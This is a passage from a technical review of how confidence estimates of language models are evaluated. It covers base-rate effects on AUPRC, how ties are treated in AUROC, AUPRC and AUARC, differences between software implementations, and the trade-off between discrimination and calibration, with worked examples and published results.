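The last fraction depends on the ranking and the one before it on the base rate. When the reviewer reaches the wrong answer at 0.60, they have found three quarters of the errors and one sixth of the right answers, a ratio of 4.5. With four errors and six right answers, the odds are $\tfrac{4}{6} \times 4.5 = 3$, so precision is 0.75. With four errors and 60 right answers, the same ratio gives odds of 0.3 and a precision of 3/13, or 0.23. At the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.90, precision falls from 0.50 to 0.09.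 The other two errors have lower scores than every right answer, so their precision is 1 in both data sets. The average precision over the four errors falls from 0.813 to 0.580.

The same formula explains why AUPRC for correct answers rises. There are now 15 right answers for every wrong one, up from 1.5, so precision never drops below 0.93. Random scores would get an AUPRC of about 0.94, so 0.982 is less impressive than it looks.

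### Why researchers recommend AUPRC for rare errors

The best argument for using AUPRC when errors are rare is that false alarms can far outnumber the errors caught, even at a low false positive rate. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a system flags every answer below some confidence threshold. It flags 80% of the errors and 5% of the right answers, which looks like a strong result on an ROC curve. But 5% of the 9,900 right answers is 495, so only 80 of the 575 flagged answers are errors, about one in seven.

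If half of the 10,000 answers were wrong, the same two rates would give 4,000 errors among 4,250 flagged answers, a precision of 94%. Both cases give the same point on the ROC curve but different points on the precision-recall curve, which shows how many flagged answers a reviewer has to check for each error found.

Recent papers, including the 2026 study of reasoning steps by Liu and colleagues, still cite the rarity of one class as a reason to rely on AUPRC. This reason holds only if the rare class is the positive class. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that they treated correct steps as positive. If so, their AUPRC does not show how hard it was to find the incorrect steps.

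### What imbalance changes, and what it does not

McDermott and colleagues accept that precision-recall curves can be more informative about how a system will perform in use, but they object to extending that claim to the area under the curve. A curve shows the precision at any threshold someone might choose. The area is a single number that researchers mostly use to pick the best of several models, often before anyone knows the threshold.

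A measure used to choose between models should be judged by which improvements raise it most, not by whether its values are high or low. AUPRC gives most weight to mistakes among the highest-scored examples, whether or not the classes are balanced. Supporters of AUPRC often say that AUROC looks too optimistic on imbalanced data. McDermott and colleagues reply that raising AUROC to a power above 1 would also lower it without changing which model comes first, and that AUROC has the same meaning at every base rate.

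Imbalance does affect how unequal those weights are. With 64 answers, moving the wrong answer at 0.60 below the right ones at 0.50, or the wrong answer at 0.90 below the right ones at 0.85, still raises AUROC by 0.042. But the gains in AUPRC for errors become much more unequal:

| Repair | Gain in AUPRC for errors, ten answers | Gain, 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer at 0.60 | 0.063 | 0.192 |
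| Wrong answer at 0.90 | 0.018 | 0.007 |

The first repair raises AUPRC 3.5 times as much as the second with ten answers, and about 29 times as much with 64. So when errors become rare, AUPRC for errors depends almost entirely on the least confident answers and becomes an even worse measure of confident errors.

### How the advice spread

McDermott and colleagues also investigated where the advice came from. They searched more than 1.5 million papers by keyword and found 8,244 that mentioned both AUROC and AUPRC. GPT-3.5 narrowed these down to 2,728, and GPT-4 Turbo to 201 that seemed to claim AUPRC is better than AUROC for imbalanced data. People then checked the results. Papers from conference proceedings and a manual search brought the total making this claim to 424. The counts reported for the automated screening add up to only 203, and the paper has no breakdown of the rest.

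Of the 424 papers, 167 gave no source for the claim, 135 cited only works that do not make it, and 122 (29%) cited at least one work that does. The most common misattribution, made 144 times, was to Davis and Goadrich's 2006 paper on the two curves. Davis and Goadrich argue that the precision-recall curve can be more informative when classes are imbalanced, but they never state that the area under it is the better measure.

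The review is evidence that many authors repeated the advice without checking it, but whether the advice is right depends on the mathematical argument. The total is probably too low, because no human read any papers that GPT-3.5 wrongly rejected.

### Groups with different base rates

A data set can also contain groups with different base rates, such as easy and hard questions. McDermott and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that AUPRC can then favour one group over the other. Suppose one group's scores are perfectly calibrated and its positives become increasingly rare. The repair that raises AUPRC the most then lies entirely within the other group, with probability approaching 1.

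This is because a calibrated model can't give many high scores to a group with few positives. If a share $\pi$ of the group is positive, at most $\pi/\tau$ of its members can have a score above $\tau$. With 1% positives, no more than 2% of the group can score above 0.5. The top of the ranking therefore consists mostly of members of the other group, and repairs at the top raise AUPRC the most. The proof assumes that repairing the highest-scoring mistake always raises AUPRC the most, so the exceptions to Theorem 2 apply here too. It also requires perfect calibration, which the paper describes as one of its main limitations.

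When AUPRC is used to evaluate confidence scores, the group it favours depends on whether correct answers or errors are the positive class. Suppose a model answers questions in English and Welsh and is usually right in English but rarely right in Welsh. If its confidence is well calibrated, its most confident answers are nearly all in English, and AUPRC for correct answers rises mainly when those answers are ranked better. AUPRC for errors starts from the least confident answers, which are mostly in Welsh, so it rises when those are ranked better. A developer who uses either measure to choose a confidence method could end up with one that works well in only one language.

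McDermott and colleagues simulated the effect with two groups, one with 5% positives and one with 1%. In the first simulation they repaired one misranked pair at a time, choosing a pair at random to improve AUROC and the pair with the highest scores to improve AUPRC. The AUPRC rule builds in the preference that the theorem predicts, so the result is more an illustration of the theorem than a test of it.

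The second simulation is a better test. At each of 25 steps, a program generated a few random reorderings, which moved each score by at most three places, and kept the one with the best overall AUROC or AUPRC. Selecting by AUROC improved both groups together, while selecting by AUPRC improved the group with more positives and lowered the other group's AUROC. Each group had only 100 members, so the group with 1% positives had about one positive case, and its AUROC depended on where that case ranked. Averaging the results over 20 simulated data sets reduces this problem.

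The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained models to predict high income, reoffending, passing the bar exam and death in intensive care, and compared groups by sex and by race for each task, making eight comparisons. In each, they measured whether models with a higher overall AUPRC also had a larger AUROC gap in favour of the group with more positives, and whether this link was stronger than the link between overall AUROC and the same gap.

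Results were mixed where the two groups had similar base rates. Where the base rates differed more, AUPRC favoured the group with the higher base rate more strongly than AUROC did. Across the eight comparisons, the strength of this effect had a Spearman correlation of 0.905 with the ratio of the base rates (p = 0.002). But these comparisons come from only four data sets, and the largest ratio was about 2.8, compared with 5 in the simulations. The paper calls the effect mild but still advises against AUPRC wherever fairness between groups matters.

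### How a weak model got a high score

When evaluators compare confidence methods on the same answers, every method has the same base rate. The base rate differs between models, however, because each model makes its own errors.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Vicuna, a smaller open model, to answer questions and state a confidence from 0 to 100%. The eight question sets covered arithmetic, common sense, dates, counting, law and business ethics. The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were:

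| Model | AUROC | AUPRC for errors | AUPRC for correct answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.512 | 0.850 | 0.155 | 0.827 |
| Vicuna | 0.521 | 0.964 | 0.041 | 0.760 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.650 | 0.790 | 0.380 | 0.660 |
| GPT-4 | 0.810 | 0.650 | 0.570 | 0.310 |

GPT-3 has a much higher AUPRC for errors than GPT-4, although its AUROC is close to chance and GPT-4's is 0.810. Its AUPRC is high because most of its answers were wrong, so even a random selection of them would consist mostly of errors. Vicuna has the highest AUPRC of all, with an AUROC of 0.521.

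A separate comparison in the same paper, using GPT-3 with a different prompt, includes accuracy and makes the pattern easy to check. Where the model's stated confidence carried almost no information, AUPRC for errors was almost the same as the share of wrong answers:

| Question set | Share of answers wrong | AUROC | AUPRC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 0.843 | 0.508 | 0.845 |
| Law | 0.551 | 0.495 | 0.558 |
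| Common sense (StrategyQA) | 0.401 | 0.503 | 0.403 |

By the same logic, GPT-3 probably got about 85% of the GSM8K problems wrong in the main comparison, and Vicuna about 96%.

Xiong and colleagues treated any value below 0.6 as a significant deviation from ideal performance, both for AUROC and for the two versions of AUPRC. A fixed threshold is reasonable for AUROC because random scores always give about 0.5, but for AUPRC it mostly tests accuracy. Averaged over the eight question sets, Vicuna's AUPRC for errors was above the threshold at 0.670 and GPT-4's was below it at 0.342, although GPT-4 had the higher AUROC (0.627 compared with 0.525). They cited GPT-4's low AUPRC for errors as a sign that it had difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4's modest AUROC supports that conclusion, but its AUPRC for errors does not unless the reader also knows how many errors it made.

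The problem also affects comparisons of prompts, since a prompt can change accuracy. For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, Xiong and colleagues compared a prompt that asked for several guesses with a probability for each, a prompt that asked the model to reason step by step before stating its confidence, and a consistency score based on five more samples from the step-by-step prompt:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | AUPRC for errors |
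|---|---|---|---|
| Several guesses | 22.8% | 0.599 | 0.802 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80.3% | 0.548 | 0.231 |
| Consistency of step-by-step answers | probably about 80% | 0.927 | 0.797 |

The prompt that asks for several guesses has almost the same AUPRC for errors as the consistency score, but its AUPRC is high because it produced many errors, whereas the consistency score ranked a much smaller number of errors very well. Averaged over five question sets, the prompt for several guesses had the highest AUPRC for errors of the six methods tested (0.625), but its AUROC was 0.659, compared with 0.745 for the best method. Its answers were less accurate than those from the step-by-step prompt on four of the five sets.

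These figures are now mainly of historical interest, although researchers still rely on the study for its other findings. The November 2026 survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* cites it as evidence that language models are overconfident. That conclusion comes from comparing stated confidence with accuracy, so the base-rate problem does not affect it.

### Newer measurements of verbalized confidence

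Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem in a larger study, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, by using AUROC and ECE instead of AUPRC. They tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects. They compared token probabilities, the confidence the model stated as a number, and the model's hedging language ("probably", "might"), which a second model converted into a score.

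When models stated their confidence as a number, larger models generally had better calibration and discrimination, but the gains levelled off with size. Models that reason at length before answering also did better. Accuracy did not reliably predict the quality of a model's confidence. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B-A22B got 67% of the questions right, about 15 percentage points fewer than DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 or Grok-3, but its confidence was among the best by all three methods. Hedging language had the best average AUROC and ECE, roughly 10% better than the next best method.

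AUROC can also mislead. Tao and colleagues found surprisingly high AUROCs for hedging language in some of the smallest models, which often ignored the instructions or expressed no uncertainty. The second model tended to rate such responses as very uncertain, and many of them were wrong. These ratings therefore separated right answers from wrong ones even though the small models had no particular ability to judge their own answers. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the study does not show how well current ones do. Lee's 2026 experiment with newer models found at best a weak positive correlation, but it used a single unusual task.

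### Taking the base rate into account

The simplest remedy is to print the base rate next to every AUPRC. With it, a reader can see at once that GPT-3's 0.845 on the date questions is no better than chance, because 84.3% of its answers were wrong. In small samples, however, chance gives more than the base rate. If $n$ answers include $n_+$ members of the positive class and no scores are tied, the mean average precision over all possible orders is

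$$\frac{1}{n}\left[H_n + \frac{n_+-1}{n-1}\,(n-H_n)\right], \qquad H_n = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n.$$

With 4 errors among 64 answers, a random ranking has an expected average precision of 0.118, nearly twice the base rate of 0.0625. An evaluator with a small sample should report this value too.

Reporting AUPRC for both classes shows the effect of accuracy, since one value usually rises as the other falls. GPT-3's 0.850 for errors on GSM8K looks less impressive next to its 0.155 for correct answers. But when a model is right 99% of the time, random confidence scores get an AUPRC of about 0.99 for correct answers and perfect ones get 1, so real differences between methods may appear only in the third decimal place.

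Some evaluators may prefer to rescale AUPRC so that random scores get about 0 and a perfect ranking gets 1:

$$\text{rescaled AUPRC} = \frac{\text{AUPRC} - \text{base rate}}{1 - \text{base rate}}.$$

This removes much of the distortion in the GPT-3.5 results. The value for the prompt that asks for several guesses drops from 0.802 to 0.13, and the value for the step-by-step prompt drops from 0.231 to 0.04. The value for the consistency score comes to about 0.75 if its accuracy was also 80.3%. The large gap between the two prompts mostly disappears, and the consistency score's value is far higher than both.

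But rescaling doesn't make AUPRC independent of the base rate. It corrects the value that random scores would get, while precision at every other point in the ranking still depends on how common the class is. In the ten-answer and 64-answer examples, which have the same ranking, the rescaled values differ:

| | Ten answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled AUPRC for errors | 0.688 | 0.552 |
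| Rescaled AUPRC for correct answers | 0.639 | 0.711 |
| AUPRC for errors, reweighted to 50% errors | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| AUPRC for correct answers, reweighted to 50% errors | 0.805 | 0.805 |

The two rescaled values can also rank methods differently. For correct answers, the step-by-step prompt scores higher (0.08) than the prompt for several guesses (0.06), but for errors it scores lower. Differences this small may be due to chance, but a reader who saw only one value would not know that the ranking depended on the class.

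Reweighting removes the direct effect of the base rate. The evaluator picks a common base rate, such as 50%, and weights the answers so that right and wrong ones have the corresponding shares of the total weight. In the 64-answer example, each wrong answer would count 15 times as much as each right one. The evaluator then computes precision and recall from the weights instead of counts. The last two rows of the table show that the results no longer depend on how many copies of the right answers there are.

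Reweighting requires the individual scores, which papers rarely publish. The result also describes a hypothetical set of answers in which half are wrong. A reviewer checking the real 64 answers would find far fewer errors per answer checked, so the unweighted precision is the better estimate of the workload. Reweighting also changes only how much each answer counts, so if a more accurate model's remaining errors are harder to detect, its reweighted AUPRC will still be lower for that reason.

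### When a strong model makes very few errors

None of these remedies helps when there are too few errors to measure. A model that is right 99% of the time makes about five errors on 500 questions, so each error carries about a fifth of the weight in the AUPRC with errors as the positive class.

Leaving out one of the four errors in the 64-answer example shows how much can depend on a single answer:

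| Error left out | AUPRC for errors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.580 | 0.792 |
| Confidence 0.90 | 0.744 | 0.944 |
| Confidence 0.60 | 0.690 | 0.778 |
| Confidence 0.40 or 0.30 | 0.412 | 0.722 |

Both measures vary a lot, but AUPRC for errors varies more. It is also much more sensitive than AUROC to right answers with very low confidence. Suppose the model gives one more right answer, with a confidence of 0.25, below all the others. AUROC falls only from 0.792 to 0.779, because the new answer is in only 4 of the 244 pairs. AUPRC for errors falls from 0.580 to 0.367, because the new answer comes first in the search for errors, which lowers precision at the first error from 1 to 1/2 and at the second from 1 to 2/3.

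Reweighting can't fix this, because it gives the same few errors more weight without showing where other errors would rank. An evaluator can instead collect more errors by asking more or harder questions, though harder questions may also change how the model's confidence relates to its errors. Until there are enough errors, listing each one with its confidence and rank is more informative than reporting an AUPRC.

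## What happens when a model uses only a few confidence values

Models that state their confidence as a number tend to reuse a few round values, so many answers have the same score. Measures treat these ties differently enough to change which confidence method looks best.

### Where the ties come from

In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked the open model Qwen3-32B to label 872 film-review sentences from the SST-2 data set as positive or negative and to state a confidence from 0 to 100. The model used only eight values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. It gave more than half of its answers a confidence of 95. Averaged over four data sets, the five most common values covered 92% of Qwen's answers and 96% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

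This probably happens because models write numbers as tokens and are strongly biased toward some of them. Letting the models reason first hardly helped, as the five most common values still covered about 90% of answers. A scale from 0 to 9 made the ties worse. Consistency scores also have ties, because with four samples per question, the share that agree can only be 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

A model may have more information about its chances of being correct than its stated confidence shows. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* found that, although nearly all scores were at the top of the scale, the average confidence of several models on a question still had a correlation of 0.50 with the question's difficulty. The paper concludes that the models have information about individual questions but lose most of it when they state a number.

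### One tied data set, several results

The ten-answer example has no ties, so suppose instead that a model gives 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong. It states 95% confidence for all of them except one wrong answer, which it gives 60%.

There are 900 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The wrong answer at 60% is in 90 of them, all in the correct order. The other 810 pairs are tied, and AUROC counts each as half:

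$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{90 + 810/2}{900} = 0.55.$$

Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, a rank correlation that psychologists have long used to study how well people judge their own answers, leaves out tied pairs. With $C$ pairs in the correct order and $D$ in the wrong order,

$$\gamma = \frac{C-D}{C+D} = \frac{90-0}{90+0} = 1.$$

Gamma is perfect although the model gave 99 of its 100 answers the same confidence, and the result depends on a single answer.

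Galil and colleagues state that $\gamma = 2\,\mathrm{AUROC} - 1$. This holds only if no right answer has the same confidence as a wrong one. Otherwise, if a share $T$ of the right-wrong pairs is tied,

$$\gamma = \frac{2\,\mathrm{AUROC}-1}{1-T}.$$

Here $T$ is 0.9, so gamma is $0.1/0.1 = 1$, whereas $2\,\mathrm{AUROC}-1$ is only 0.1. The condition matters a great deal for verbalized confidence, but rarely for the image classifiers that Galil and colleagues studied, because their scores are probabilities with many decimal places.

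Spearman's $\rho$ gives tied answers their average rank. The answer at 60% has rank 1, and the others share rank 51, the average of 2 to 100. Right answers have a mean rank of 51 and wrong ones 46. The standard deviation of the ranks is only 4.97, compared with 28.9 if all the scores were different. Dividing by this smaller number gives a $\rho$ of 0.30. The earlier formula for $\rho$ from AUROC and accuracy would give 0.05, because it assumes there are no ties. Pearson's $r$ is also 0.30, because with only two confidence values, rank is a linear function of confidence.

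ECE and the Brier score need no tie rule, because neither depends on how the answers are ranked. The model's ECE is 0.047, which looks good. Its Brier score is 0.087, barely better than the 0.09 it would get by stating 90% every time.

### Joining the points of a precision-recall curve

A group of tied answers provides only one point on a precision-recall curve. With errors as the class to find, the example has just two points. Flagging only the answer at 60% gives a recall of 0.1 and a precision of 1. Flagging everything gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1. The area depends on how the evaluator fills the gap between them:

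| Rule for the gap | AUPRC for errors |
|---|---|
| Steps (average precision) | 0.19 |
| Straight line | 0.595 |
| Davis and Goadrich's interpolation, as a continuous curve | 0.220 |

With steps, the first error contributes $0.1 \times 1$ and the other nine contribute $0.9 \times 0.1$, for a total of 0.19. The straight line replaces the second term with $0.9 \times 0.55$, where 0.55 is the average of the two precisions.

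The straight line overstates precision. Suppose a reviewer checks the answer at 60% and then a random half of the 99 tied answers. On average they find 5.5 of the 10 errors, a recall of 0.55, but they have checked 50.5 answers, so precision is about 0.11. At the same recall, the line gives a precision of 0.55, which checking tied answers at random would not reach on average.

Straight lines between points are correct on an ROC curve. Both of its rates divide by a fixed total, either the number of right answers or the number of wrong ones, so checking a random half of a tied group moves both rates halfway to the next point on average. This is also why the area under the straight line gives half credit for each tied pair. Precision doesn't follow a straight line, because it divides by the number of answers checked so far, which keeps growing. In the example, precision drops steeply once the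 reviewer starts on the tied group, because each further error comes with ten right answers on average.

Davis and Goadrich therefore interpolate the counts and compute precision from them. Suppose that between two points the number of errors found rises from $TP_A$ to $TP_B$ and the number of false alarms from $FP_A$ to $FP_B$. After $x$ further errors, precision is

$$\frac{TP_A + x}{TP_A + x + FP_A + \dfrac{FP_B-FP_A}{TP_B-TP_A}\,x}.$$

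In the example this equals $(1+x)/(1+11x)$. It falls from 1 to 0.17 after one further error, then slowly to 0.1. Davis and Goadrich calculate it only for whole numbers of errors and connect those points with straight lines, which gives an area of 0.249. Integrating the formula as a continuous curve gives 0.220. The difference is noticeable because there are only ten errors.

When positives are very rare, a straight line can inflate the area much more. Davis and Goadrich describe a data set of 433 positive and 56,164 negative examples, and a curve built from a single point at a recall of 0.02 and a precision of 1. The area under the curve is 0.031 with their interpolation and 0.50 with a straight line.

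Ties affect AUPRC for correct answers less in this example. The area is 0.909 when computed with steps and 0.955 when computed with a straight line that starts from a precision of 1. The base rate is 0.90.

### How straight lines reward ties

The accuracy-rejection curve shows how accurate the remaining answers are as a system withholds more of the least confident ones. The area under it, AUARC, is higher for better methods. By convention the curve ends at an accuracy of 1 when the system withholds everything.

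This end point can inflate the area when many answers share the highest confidence. In the example of 100 answers, withholding the one at 60% raises accuracy from 0.90 to 0.909. The next threshold withholds everything. If a straight line connects to the end point, accuracy appears to rise steadily to 1 as the system withholds more answers, and the area is 0.954. If the curve is drawn in steps, accuracy stays at 0.909 and the area is also 0.909.

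With a straight line, a model even gains area by giving every answer the same confidence. If a share $a$ of its answers is right, its area is $(1+a)/2$ with the straight line and $a$ with steps.

Merdjanovska and colleagues tested how much the choice matters. Besides SST-2, they used 2,210 sentences from film reviews with five levels of sentiment (SST-5), 6,000 questions from Yahoo Answers sorted into ten topics, and 8,604 pairs of an Amazon search and a product, with four levels of relevance. They compared plain verbalized confidence, the token probability of the label, consistency sampling with four answers per question, and two variants of verbalized confidence. In top-2, the model outputs its two best guesses with a probability for each, and the evaluator uses the probability of the best guess. In verbalization sampling, the evaluator averages four sampled verbalized confidences.

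The table shows AUARC averaged over the four data sets, with each method's rank in brackets. The service the study used did not provide token probabilities for Claude.

| Method | Qwen, straight lines | Qwen, steps | Claude, straight lines | Claude, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency sampling | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) | 0.814 (1) | 0.703 (4) |
| Plain verbalized confidence | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) | 0.801 (2) | 0.771 (3) |
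| Top-2 | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) | 0.795 (4) | 0.775 (2) |
| Verbalization sampling | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) | 0.795 (3) | 0.790 (1) |
| Token probability | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) | – | – |

For both models, consistency sampling drops from first place to last. Token probability, which has almost no ties, has the same area either way.

The random baseline shows how misleading the straight-line figures are. Random scores without ties have an AUARC close to the model's accuracy, which for Qwen was 0.652. If about 65% of Qwen's answers were right, giving them all the same confidence would produce a straight-line area of about 0.83, higher than any of the five methods achieved. With steps, that constant confidence would get 0.65, only slightly below consistency sampling's 0.683.

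### Steps or random tie-breaking

Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend drawing the curve in steps because steps show what a system with a fixed threshold can do. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023), an earlier paper on confidence estimation, argues that using fixed thresholds can underestimate the area under the curve. If a system has to answer exactly 75% of questions and the cutoff falls within a group that shares the same confidence value, the system can answer a random part of that group. The paper therefore adds random noise to break ties.

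Both rules describe something a system could do, unlike the straight line. Between two thresholds, random tie-breaking gives an expected accuracy above the steps but below the line. In the group with the highest confidence, it matches the steps, because a random part of that group is on average as accurate as the whole group. In the example of 100 answers, random tie-breaking has an expected area of 0.909, the same as the steps to three decimals.

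This qualifies a criticism by Merdjanovska and colleagues, who note that the evaluation software LM-Polygraph sets a threshold at every answer, even when scores are tied. They argue that breaking ties at random then approximates straight lines. That may be roughly true between two nearby thresholds, but not in the top group, where the straight line rises to 1 while the expected accuracy under random tie-breaking stays flat. The difference is large for a method such as consistency sampling, which may put most answers in that group.

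Random tie-breaking has the drawback that the result changes from run to run. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, avoids this by calculating the average over all possible orders. It does so for AURC, the average error rate as answers are kept in order of confidence. Suppose a tied group has $g$ answers, $b$ of them wrong, and comes after $t$ answers with $a$ errors. After the first $j$ answers of the group, the expected error rate is

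$$\frac{a + jb/g}{t+j}.$$

The usual formula for AURC, as given in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), assumes no ties. If an evaluator applies it to the example and leaves tied answers in file order, AURC can range from 0.006, if the tied errors come last, to 0.302, if they come first. The averaged version is 0.091 regardless of the order.

When a score has only a few values, most of the curve can depend on the tie rule. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) asks models whether they would keep or withdraw each answer and whether they would bet on it, then combines the two replies into a score from 0 to 3. It sorts the answers by this score, measures accuracy as the share kept ranges from 10% to 100%, and joins the points with straight lines. Starting at 10% avoids the artificial end point, but a four-value score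 has at most three thresholds that keep some answers and withhold others. For most other points on the curve, the evaluator has to split a group of tied answers.

### Weighting digits by their probability

Ties also limit a system's choice of thresholds. On SST-2, when the 23.6% of Qwen's answers with the lowest stated confidence were withheld, 97.9% of the remaining answers were correct. The next available threshold withheld 39.7%. A system that needed at least 98% accuracy would have to use that higher threshold, even though the lower one missed the target by only one answer.

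Merdjanovska and colleagues propose a remedy that uses the probabilities behind the stated number. When a model writes "95", it also assigns a probability to every other digit it could have written in each place. The method takes the expected value:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\;P(\text{tens digit} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\;P(\text{units digit} = d).$$

Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The score is then $87 + 4 = 91$ instead of 95. If the model also wrote "95" for another answer, the probabilities would almost certainly be slightly different, so the two scores would no longer be tied.

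The formula is approximate because the probabilities for the units digit depend on the tens digit the model has already written. An exact calculation would need a separate run for each possible tens digit. The method also requires access to token probabilities and a model that writes each digit as a separate token.

With this method, Qwen's scores had at least 630 distinct values per data set, compared with at most 12 for plain verbalized confidence. On SST-2, a system could reach 98% accuracy by withholding 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. The results over all four data sets, with AUARC computed in steps, were:

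| Method | AUROC | AUARC | ECE | Cost relative to the label alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verbalized confidence | 0.661 | 0.713 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Token probability | 0.623 | 0.723 | 0.283 | 1.0 |
| Top-2 | 0.689 | 0.731 | 0.202 | 2.3 |
| Verbalization sampling | 0.678 | 0.734 | 0.238 | 6.8 |
| Digits weighted by probability | 0.670 | 0.736 | 0.234 | 1.7 |

Weighting the digits improves on plain verbalized confidence without extra compute. Its AUARC is the highest in the comparison, but only 0.002 above that of verbalization sampling, which takes four times as much compute. Digit weighting makes the scores finer-grained but not much better calibrated, and Top-2 has better AUROC and ECE.

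Token probability has a higher AUARC than plain verbalized confidence (0.723 against 0.713) but a lower AUROC (0.623 against 0.661), partly because AUROC and AUARC treat ties differently. AUROC gives half credit for every tied pair, while an AUARC curve drawn with steps gives no credit for accuracy between thresholds. If the curve were drawn with straight lines, plain verbalized confidence would have the higher AUARC as well as the higher AUROC. The two methods also use different prompts, so they may differ in accuracy, which affects AUARC directly.

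### Different software, different AUPRC

Evaluators usually use their software's rule for the gaps rather than choosing one themselves. *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, *Genome Biology*, 2024) compared ten tools that, by its estimate, researchers had used in more than 3,000 published studies. On one data set, the tools gave six different AUPRC values, from 0.416 to 0.684. Most of the tools gave identical AUROC values.

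That data set was an extreme case of ties. The task was to identify one type of immune cell among 836,148 blood cells, and the classifier assigned that type to every cell in one cluster and to no others. Muschelli (2019) points out in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* that a score with two values has only one useful threshold, so nearly the whole area depended on how each tool filled the gaps between points on the curve. Steps generally gave the lowest values and straight lines the highest.

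The choice of tool also changed rankings in a competition to predict a complication of pregnancy, where one of the 13 teams came first when some tools computed the scores and last when others did. One tool, PerfMeas, ranked tied cases by their order in the input file. In the example of 100 answers, this could make average precision for errors anything from 0.16 to 1, depending on where the file lists the errors.

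Chen and colleagues analysed the versions available in August 2023. The current documentation of two widely used Python libraries describes these rules, which would give the following results for the example:

| Function | Rule for the gap | AUPRC for errors |
|---|---|---|
| `average_precision_score` in scikit-learn | steps | 0.19 |
| `auc` in scikit-learn, applied to the precision-recall points | straight lines | 0.595 |
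| `AUC` in Keras, with the precision-recall option | Davis and Goadrich's interpolation | about 0.22 |

The documentation of scikit-learn's *average_precision_score* warns that joining the points of a precision-recall curve with straight lines can overstate a model's performance. The function did this before version 0.19. Dingwall, in *Stepping away from linear interpolation*, showed that the old method systematically favoured models with few distinct scores when the positive class was the rarer one. The function still uses steps instead of straight lines in version 1.9, dated June 2026 (scikit-learn, *Version 1.9*, 2026).

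Scikit-learn's general *auc* function still joins the points it receives with straight lines. This is correct for ROC curves, but not for precision-recall or accuracy-rejection curves with large gaps between points. Merdjanovska and colleagues found this function in the published code of several studies that report the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC), probably because scikit-learn has no dedicated function for AUARC.

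By default, Keras' *metric_auc* uses 200 thresholds instead of one for each distinct score. Evenly spaced thresholds are about 0.005 apart, close enough to separate whole percentages. But token probabilities are often very close to 1, and the function would treat 0.997 and 0.999 as tied. According to the documentation of TensorFlow, which includes the same function, the approximation may be poor if scores are not spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. Evaluators can avoid this by setting their own thresholds.

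### What to report about ties

Readers can judge how much the tie rule could matter from the number of distinct confidence values and the share of answers at the most common one. In the example, there are two distinct values, and 99% of answers have the most common one. For AUROC and gamma, the share of right-wrong pairs that are tied is even more informative. A reader who knows that gamma is 1 and that 90% of these pairs are tied can calculate that AUROC is 0.55.

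A report of a rank-based result should also state whether ties received half credit or average ranks, were excluded, were ordered at random, or were averaged over all orders. If ties are broken at random, the evaluator should repeat the calculation and report how much the result varies. For AUPRC and AUARC, the report should state whether the points are joined by steps, straight lines or interpolated counts, and name the function and its version. Chen and colleagues recommend calculating AUPRC in more than one valid way where possible, for example with steps and with continuous interpolation. If changing one of these rules reverses the order of two methods, the data do not support ranking one above the other on that measure alone.

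## Good ranking with wrong numbers, and right numbers with no ranking

One of two models can have better discrimination while the other has better calibration, because discrimination depends only on the order of the confidence scores and calibration depends on their values. Which model is preferable depends on what the user will do with the scores, and also on what can be fixed afterwards. An evaluator can often correct the values, but usually not the order.

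### Two models for an investor

Galil and colleagues imagine two models that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is always 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong.

Model A's confidence equals its accuracy, so its ECE is 0. All its right-wrong pairs are tied, so its AUROC is 0.5. Model B ranks every right prediction above every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1. But its predictions at 0.6 are right 100% of the time and those at 0.4 are never right. Both groups have a gap of 0.4, and so does the weighted average. The Brier scores are

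$$\text{A: } 0.95 \times 0.05^2 + 0.05 \times 0.95^2 = 0.0475, \qquad \text{B: } 0.4 \times 0.4^2 + 0.6 \times 0.4^2 = 0.16.$$

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 40% |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.40 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0475 | 0.16 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |

Galil and colleagues report the same ECEs but Brier scores of 0.096 and 0.54. These Brier scores match the version that adds the squared differences for all three outcomes, if each model splits its remaining probability evenly between the other two. When model B is wrong, for example, it assigns 0.4 to its prediction and 0.3 to each alternative, so the sum is $0.4^2 + 0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.74$. They also report an AURC of 0.12 for model B, but the definition gives $0.6 - 0.4\ln 2.5 = 0.23$. Model A comes first on all three measures with either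 set of figures.

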